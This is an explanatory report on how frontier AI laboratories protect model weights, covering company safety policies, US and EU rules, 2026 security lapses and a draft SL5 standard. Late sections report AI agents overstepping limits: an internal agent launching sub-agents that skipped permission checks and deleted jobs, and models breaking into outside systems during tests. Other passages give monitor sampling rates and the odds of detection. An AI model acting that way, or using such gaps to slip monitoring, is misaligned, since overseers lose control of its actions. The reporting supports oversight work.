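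The history of the ASL-3 standard fits his mixed verdict. The policy gave Anthropic a deadline for improving its security that no law or customer had set. Anthropic also says the policy helped it treat safeguards as requirements for releasing models. When the deadline came, though, the company met a narrower standard than it had announced, and it abandoned the next standard before defining it.

Some critics doubted that this was a normal revision. They said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company to pause under certain conditions, and that people had chosen jobs partly for that reason. They argued that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can rewrite its policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible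 for the impression that it had bound itself.

The 2023 text gives each side some support. It included a procedure for changing the policy and an exception for extreme emergencies, so nobody could reasonably have expected it to stay the same. But the company also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, without making this depend on what competitors did, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

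### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised

Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted similar policies after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two security standards, High and Critical, but in 2025 the company had not yet defined the Critical standard. The table compares the 2025 versions of both frameworks with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and shows what each company planned for its most dangerous models.

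| Company | Trigger for the strongest protection | Attacker to be stopped | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could fit two years of progress into one | None guaranteed; research on resisting the strongest attackers, and roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic, with an outside reviewer for its risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | AI research that needs almost no people | Most standard state operations (roughly SL4), as a recommendation | Nobody named |
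| OpenAI | AI that improves itself, or that can break into many well-defended systems unaided | Not stated | Internal and independent audits, with public summaries |

Google DeepMind's framework is the clearest about how much protection a model needs, because anyone can look up what SL3 or SL4 involves. But the company calls these levels recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's High standard lists sensible practices without specifying which attackers they should stop, so two experts could agree on everything OpenAI had done and still disagree about whether it met the standard. OpenAI also promised to publish summaries of audits, including independent ones, which would be useful if they disclosed any weaknesses.

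OpenAI also set a very high threshold for its Critical standard. A model would meet it for self-improvement if, for example, it could produce a generation's worth of progress in models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. By then a thief would already have had good reason to steal the model, and a laboratory that only then began strengthening its security would finish far too late.

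A critic of all three policies argued in 2025 that even SL4 would be inadequate for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because after a theft the developer would lose the lead it needed for safety work. The critic didn't expect any company to run at SL5 immediately, but wanted laboratories to prepare so that they could switch to it quickly. The critic also wanted companies to state what security they would consider right if they had no competitors, so that the public could see how it differed from their actual security. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

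By then all three companies had made their promises depend on what others did. OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These conditions work only if companies can see how well their rivals are protected, but the secrecy that keeps a laboratory's defences from attackers also hides them from competitors. Each company therefore has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners, and cannot easily prove that it is not doing so itself.

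## What governments asked for and required

Unlike a rival company, a government can hold all the laboratories in its territory to one standard and inspect them. In December 2026, the European Union's AI Act was the only American or European measure since 2023 that still required frontier laboratories in general to protect their models. It largely let them choose which attackers to defend against.

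Governments can ask companies to protect their models, with no penalty for refusing. They can require companies to describe their protections to the public or an agency. They can go further and require protection, and they can have someone outside the company check that it works. The table sorts the main measures from 2023 to 2025 in this way.

| Measure | Kind | Attackers in the text | Status in December 2026 |
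|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Asks | Insiders | Never binding |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Requires disclosure to the government | "Sophisticated threats" | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Requires protection of some weights held abroad | Foreign adversaries | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Asks agencies to help companies | "Malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others" | Government policy |
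| EU AI Act and code of practice, 2025 | Requires protection and allows checks | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Requires public disclosure | "Internal or external parties" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Requires public disclosure | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

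### American measures that did not last

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The commitments came two months before Anthropic published its own safety policy and ten months before RAND's report.

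The commitments held each company to the protection it already gave its most valuable trade secrets. Linwei Ding had finished copying Google's chip documents less than three months earlier, so that standard guaranteed little. The commitments also did not assign any outsider to check compliance.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was stricter. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and computer security protected them. Officials could have used the answers to compare laboratories, which outsiders could not do. But the order set no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by reporting weak protection. In September 2024 the department proposed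 a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued an export rule that mainly concerned advanced chips. It also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time and set security standards for storing them abroad. This was the only American measure in the table that made protection a legal condition. Its reach was narrow because export licences govern what a company sends out of the country and do not stop theft. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

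The administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, applies mainly to the government rather than to private companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It directed defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, among others, to work with AI developers on protecting their technology. For data centres that would run AI on military and intelligence data, it called for defences against "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is roughly RAND's SL5, but the plan set no such goal for the companies' own data centres, where the same models might be stored. In December 2025 Congress similarly ordered the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, which can apply to a laboratory as a military supplier but not to laboratories in general.

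### Describing protection in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

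A company can therefore break the law by failing to do what it published, but not by publishing a modest plan. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "industry best practice", which almost any company could claim to follow. Outsiders can easily test a more specific promise, such as one that two people will approve every access to the weights.

The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Stealing weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model if nobody was hurt. The 2023 break-in that OpenAI did not make public would not have counted either, since the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt.

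New York's legislature passed a stronger text in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have made companies describe protections against unauthorized access "including by sophisticated actors", which covers state hackers. It would not have required companies to stop them, but a company with no defence against them would have had to admit it or mislead the public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

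### What "adequate" means in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply.

A company that signs the code must set a security goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the company decides which other attackers to expect. The code lists measures to meet the goal, such as encrypting weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. Anthropic signed the code about two months after removing "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard. The code doesn't set out how skilled an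 insider the defences must stop, so Anthropic could argue that stopping less sophisticated insiders is enough.

The code also exempts any model less capable than one anyone can download, in line with the sceptics' objection that such models need no guarding. Meta refused to sign the code but must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could change a company's decision about security spending. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a company turned down a $50 million security programme because it would save only $20 million on average. If that company has $20 billion in revenue and skipping the programme brings a 10% chance of the maximum European fine, $600 million, the average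 saving rises to $80 million, which is more than the programme costs. A 10% chance of a single $1 million fine in California would add only $100,000 to the average saving.

This assumes the Commission could show that the protection was inadequate. A company can point to its own security goal, and a regulator who wanted it to resist state hackers would have to base the argument on the word "adequate", which the Act does not define.

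### An accord and five letters

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments in full. They include controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but none concerns people stealing the models.

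In that respect the accord asks for less than the 2023 commitments, which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had also made. A likely reason is that the laboratories' own AI agents had broken into outside systems that year, so officials were more worried about what models might do to others. An auditor checking how well a company contained its agents might also notice weak protection of the weights, but the accord doesn't ask auditors to look for it. The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it didn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

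The next day Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for their measures against such theft. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, that Khanna thought theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

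The questions were better than anything in the state laws because they covered failed attempts and thefts that had hurt nobody. But a member of the minority party can't compel answers, and none of the five companies appears to have published any by early December. A company that answered publicly in detail would tell rivals and spies how earlier attacks had failed, so it might reasonably insist on a private briefing.

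In early December Khanna spoke at a shadow hearing on AI and cyber risks from the rivalry with China. A shadow hearing is an unofficial session that the minority party can hold without the majority's consent. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) shows how easily discussion could move from model weights to other subjects.

### Bills that could go further

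Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill had not advanced beyond two House committees by September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering it in late October.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the main gap in California's law by counting any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injured anyone. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. A new Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for these frameworks. Those requirements could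 create the first general American duty to protect weights, or merely list the subjects a framework must discuss.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their measures were adequate. Under the bill, measures are adequate if they are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A foreign government could use a stolen model to catch up in AI without causing such an incident, so a verifier could approve defences that a state could get past.

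The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects, including those of California and New York and an Illinois law that requires safety audits. Replacing them would strengthen security only if the federal requirements were stricter.

A broader House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the measures protecting model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would give Congress an assessment independent of the laboratories. Other proposals target thieves. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report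 on Chinese models on 20 November that recommended sharing threat information and penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly. Such penalties might discourage distillation by companies that sell their products openly, but an intelligence service that expects to stay hidden has less to fear from them.

### Who should carry the burden

The case for leaving security to the companies is that a laboratory is the first to suffer if its best model is stolen, because it loses its lead, and that its engineers know its systems better than any regulator. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to pause most new product features and strengthen its defences shows that a company can make an expensive choice that no American law requires. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes, and then rejects, a further argument from supporters of light regulation, that companies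 already want to avoid both Chinese domination and a technical catastrophe.

Arnold compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk AI almost unregulated, but for the most dangerous models he wants government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He wants the government to share the cost. He also doubts that a transparency law, like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2025, could stop espionage. California's law partly supports his doubt, because a company can comply with it and still have weak defences.

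Anthropic later asked for more regulation itself. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a law that would require large developers to run a security programme "robust to external and insider threats", give an agency detailed documents on request, and regularly test their defences and report the kinds of weakness they found. In February the company had stopped promising to protect later models against states on its own. Together, these steps suggest that one of the laboratories most concerned about theft didn't think private incentives were enough. The proposal would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so it would spare small rivals the costs that sometimes lead established companies to welcome regulation.

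Companies also find it hard to agree on a standard among themselves. Crowell & Moring warned that the accord's plan for regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A legal requirement would avoid that problem and stop a careless rival from gaining an advantage by spending less on security, at least within one country.

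A separate argument is that governments have intelligence that laboratories lack. A laboratory can study its own network logs, but it can't see that a foreign service has recruited someone at its chip supplier or used a new hacking tool against another country's ministry. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, puts more of the duty on the laboratories. Gupta reports her saying that they should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

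Sharing intelligence is easier for governments and companies to accept than requirements, since it needn't impose a duty on anyone, but it works only if companies act on what they learn. A warning that a state is trying to recruit data-centre staff is of little use to a company that has decided vetting them costs too much. The case for requirements therefore depends on whether companies would spend too little on security even when they knew the threat. They have a reason to, because some of the harm from theft falls on outsiders.

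Governments may not keep secrets safe either. Chinese hackers took the personnel records of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017. An agency that collected detailed security documents from every laboratory would have a record of all their weaknesses. Outside auditors would add more people whom a spy could recruit, which is why Anthropic proposed that anyone with privileged access to a dangerous model also have to meet security requirements.

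## How well the laboratories were protected in 2026

Governments had barely begun to inspect frontier laboratories by the end of 2026, so most of the public evidence about the laboratories' defences came from anonymous sources, the companies' own reports, and accidents. This evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. Much less is known about the other laboratories.

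### A rating from anonymous sources

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Stopping most state operations would take SL4. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied the companies' security practices and now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She was slightly harsher than the anonymous sources, saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, the former National Security Agency official, said they could do a lot more. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting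 its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. In the reply as Gupta reports it, Anthropic did not dispute the rating.

The assessments behind the rating aren't public, so outsiders can't tell who made them or what the companies lacked. A company could be "just below" SL3 because it lacked one measure, or because it had hardly any defence against its own staff. Two competent assessors could also rate the same company differently, since RAND's report includes no certification procedure.

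Readers can check part of the rating against Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders with access to the weights, so the company does not fully meet SL3 as RAND defines it. This supports Rosen's judgment of Anthropic but is no evidence about OpenAI.

The report came out in the same week that the National Security Agency warned about AI laboratories' discoveries in breaking encryption. An adversary that stole those discoveries or made them independently could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data. The agency also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A theft could therefore expose secrets sent years earlier, even if the senders later adopted better encryption.

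### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of the limits of its own security. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 repeated the exclusions in its ASL-3 standard. The company claimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. Stopping them, it said, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

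Anthropic excluded the same attackers in the August edition and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its claim about them is an informed guess, and one that makes Anthropic look less negligent.

Both editions list ten security measures, including the limit on outgoing data and two measures Anthropic had described in 2024, physical security keys and approval by a second employee. A thief with a stolen password would also need an Anthropic-approved laptop and an approved network location. Users with high-level cloud privileges have to log in again every hour, and Anthropic's systems block copying the weights to outside cloud storage.

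Most of these barriers do little against an employee who works with the weights. Such an employee already has the key, the laptop and the right location, and can give a believable reason for the request. The main remaining barriers are the colleague's approval, the limits on moving data and the monitoring. This helps explain why Anthropic described ten sensible measures but still said it couldn't reliably stop its own trusted staff.

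The lists don't show how well the measures work. In February Anthropic marked a deletion in its description of only one measure, approval by a second employee. In August it removed caveats about six of the ten measures without saying which. The defences may have developed more weaknesses, or Anthropic may have been franker in its internal version and so had more to remove. Either way, outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

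Anthropic expected security to get harder because it was adding computers from many providers, some less secure than others, and thought its models were improving faster than its defences. The models may also be strengthening the attackers. In its *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026), the company said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers.

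If that is right, RAND's attacker grades from 2024 need adjusting, because they depend on an operation's staff and budget. One professional with good AI tools might now do what once took a small criminal gang. A laboratory could then lose a level of protection without changing anything. Defenders have AI tools too, so the net effect is unclear. Anthropic's evidence also comes from the attackers it caught.

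### Who checked, and what the others disclosed

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section of the August report on models that act against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The review concerned a danger other than theft, and reading a company's description of its defences does not test them.

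Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, who thought it should do so next time. The statements about weight security therefore remain essentially a self-assessment. They are more believable than most because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses, which makes its admission that it can't stop states better evidence than its claim to stop most criminals.

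OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published a comparable list of attackers they can't stop. The Financial Times rating covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may well be the best protected of the five because it has long defended itself against states, but Linwei Ding's thefts are a reason not to assume so. Anthropic has admitted the most, so comparing the companies by their admissions would be unfair to it.

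### Lapses, and how they came to light

In April 2026, the month Anthropic began its company-wide security effort, it learned that outsiders had been using one of its most capable models without permission. Several contractors at firms that Anthropic paid to label data (judge and correct a model's answers) had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, whose abilities had helped prompt the security effort.

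The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the company learned about it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The quick response was worth much less because Anthropic hadn't found the problem itself.

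The same investigation of contractors found a longer lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters for dangerous biology were off for all the outside workers who rated Claude's answers. The lapse covered about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

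In 2026 Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to models on Anthropic's servers, so its source code does not contain model weights.

Neither the contractors' access nor the exposure of Claude Code's source code was reported to involve the theft of model weights. The contractors never had a copy of the model to keep or alter, and Anthropic could cancel their key. The source code leak irreversibly exposed know-how but did not give anyone a working model. The two incidents are better evidence about carelessness and detection than about whether a spy could reach the weights.

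In a third lapse, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. People found out because one of these deleted many other jobs. If it had quietly copied files instead, nobody would have had a reason to look. Anthropic believed the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but couldn't confirm this because it wasn't recording the employee's use of AI.

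Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive machines. The monitor is a second AI model that reads samples of the first model's activity. It read 25% of the consequential actions taken by the company's common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. With random, independent sampling at 0.2%, it would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 exchanges by an agent, and about an 86% chance for 1,000 exchanges. It could also fail to recognize a problem in an exchange it read. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

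By then laboratory security had come to include containing models as well as stopping thieves. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that Claude models had carried out during tests. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access, 10 of 122 runs led to unauthorized actions against real targets, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A model able to do this might one day copy its own weights out of the company. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data would obstruct it much as they obstruct a human thief, but a model may already have the access that a thief has to obtain.

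### Losing a model by answering questions

Distillation needs no access to the weights, so a laboratory could lose part of what makes its model valuable even if it guarded the weights perfectly. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed a distillation campaign to people connected with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total in its February accusations against three other Chinese laboratories, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their users' conversations to Claude without telling them.

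The attribution again rests on Anthropic's own data, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the loss. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them becomes clearly better at risky tasks, such as programming, hacking or biology. The Alibaba campaign was about 15,000 times the volume threshold, but it would meet the second condition only if the answers were useful for training. Many of them may have been repetitive or about subjects in which Qwen was already good.

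Anthropic's main defence is to make Claude's answers less useful as training material. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. It also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments that Claude writes between steps of a longer task, because those comments reveal how Claude decides what to do next. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at programming and hacking than models trained on the originals, though the results in biology were mixed. In mid-July the paraphrasing covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described it as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

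A laboratory that strengthens only its defences against distillation may push its most capable rivals towards stealing the weights. If a rival can't learn enough from a model's answers, or can't open accounts because the company checks its customers more carefully, theft becomes relatively more worthwhile. Anthropic acknowledged this in August.

### What SL5 would take

The most concrete plan for stopping the strongest states comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the first draft of its requirements. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Contributors included people who had run security at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity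 at the National Security Agency, though they did not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

Thiergart and colleagues focused on requirements that take years to meet. The table compares some of them with the ten measures Anthropic listed in February.

| Subject | Anthropic's listed measures | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Barriers between more and less sensitive systems | No connection to any outside network |
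| Moving the weights | A limit on how fast data can leave | A physical limit, with larger transfers only on encrypted drives |
| People | A second employee approves access | Five grades of vetting, and nobody alone in the most sensitive areas |
| Software | Only approved programs on staff computers | Only tested and signed code on systems that hold the weights |
| Buildings | None listed | Rooms based on US standards for classified material, with shielding against stray signals |

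The draft would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small groups of computers inside the isolated network, each in a single building. Researchers could work elsewhere on the isolated network, including at other sites, but any system that read the weights directly would have to be inside an enclave.

The physical limit on data leaving an enclave would make it hard to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff might carry encrypted drives between sites once a day. Drives can carry a lot, since moving five terabytes a day is equivalent to a steady connection of about 460 megabits per second, but the sites could combine what they had learned only once a day. The draft acknowledges that some distributed training might prove impossible under this rule.

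Chips are another obstacle. The draft calls for AI processors that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine or has physical access to the chip, but Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips didn't yet do this. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, relied on a separate central processor to isolate the model's memory. Chip makers need years to develop these protections, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to ask well before then.

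The draft leaves some of the hardest problems open. Its vetting system is meant to be the strongest a private company can run, but Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure it would be enough without government help. They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to corrupt a model. The first version includes no measures designed specifically for a model that tries to escape or sabotage research, though many of its defences against states would also help.

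### Whether the price is too high

Rosen warned that stronger security could slow development, and expected it to weaken a company's competitive position and impose real economic costs. Other security experts blamed the weak defences on the same pressures and on the lack of government involvement, according to World Journal. When Anthropic dropped its promise to protect later models against states, it had already argued that a company might not be able to reach the highest security levels alone. The strongest argument against state-proof security is therefore that a company could perhaps pay for the buildings but would fall behind rivals that hadn't built them.

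The strength of this case depends on how likely a theft is. If a laboratory were nine months ahead of its rivals and isolation slowed its research by a fifth, it would lose about 2.4 months of its lead in a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation would preserve more of it on average only by cutting that year's chance of theft by more than about 27 percentage points (2.4 divided by 9). Someone who thinks a state is very likely to steal the model would accept that delay, but isolation can't reduce the risk by that much if theft is already unlikely. Outsiders have no good estimate of the chance. The calculation also ignores the harm to everyone else, which a company has less reason to consider.

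The SL5 Task Force would reduce the burden of security by starting with the models a thief would most want. Its main example is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, Thiergart and colleagues argue, the company gains more from using a model to speed up its own research than from serving customers with it, so cutting the model off from the internet loses fewer sales. If isolating one internal model slowed the hypothetical laboratory's research by only 5%, the laboratory would lose about 0.6 months of its lead, and isolation would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by about 7 percentage points.

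Anthropic already has a candidate for an isolated network. Its August report described Model 2, an unreleased system that the company planned to use only internally. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Isolating Model 2 wouldn't affect customers, but it would affect the researchers whose work the model was built to support. Anthropic's October announcement about isolated environments didn't name the models it would run in them.

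Protecting only internal models leaves a gap when a company releases something similar. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations and sells Fable 5 widely with more filters, but the two models have the same weights. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 too, because the filters are separate from the weights. For models like these, an isolated network protects the weights only until release. This protection could still be valuable if it gave the company several months to test the model and prepare defences against misuse.

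The task force's plan would also have a laboratory pay now for the slow parts, such as secure buildings and better chips, and accept the daily inconvenience of isolation only when it judged a model dangerous enough. The laboratory would have to recognize that moment at least six months in advance. If Anthropic's estimate of early 2027 for automating large research teams is right, the moment could come at least a year before the task force's target date.
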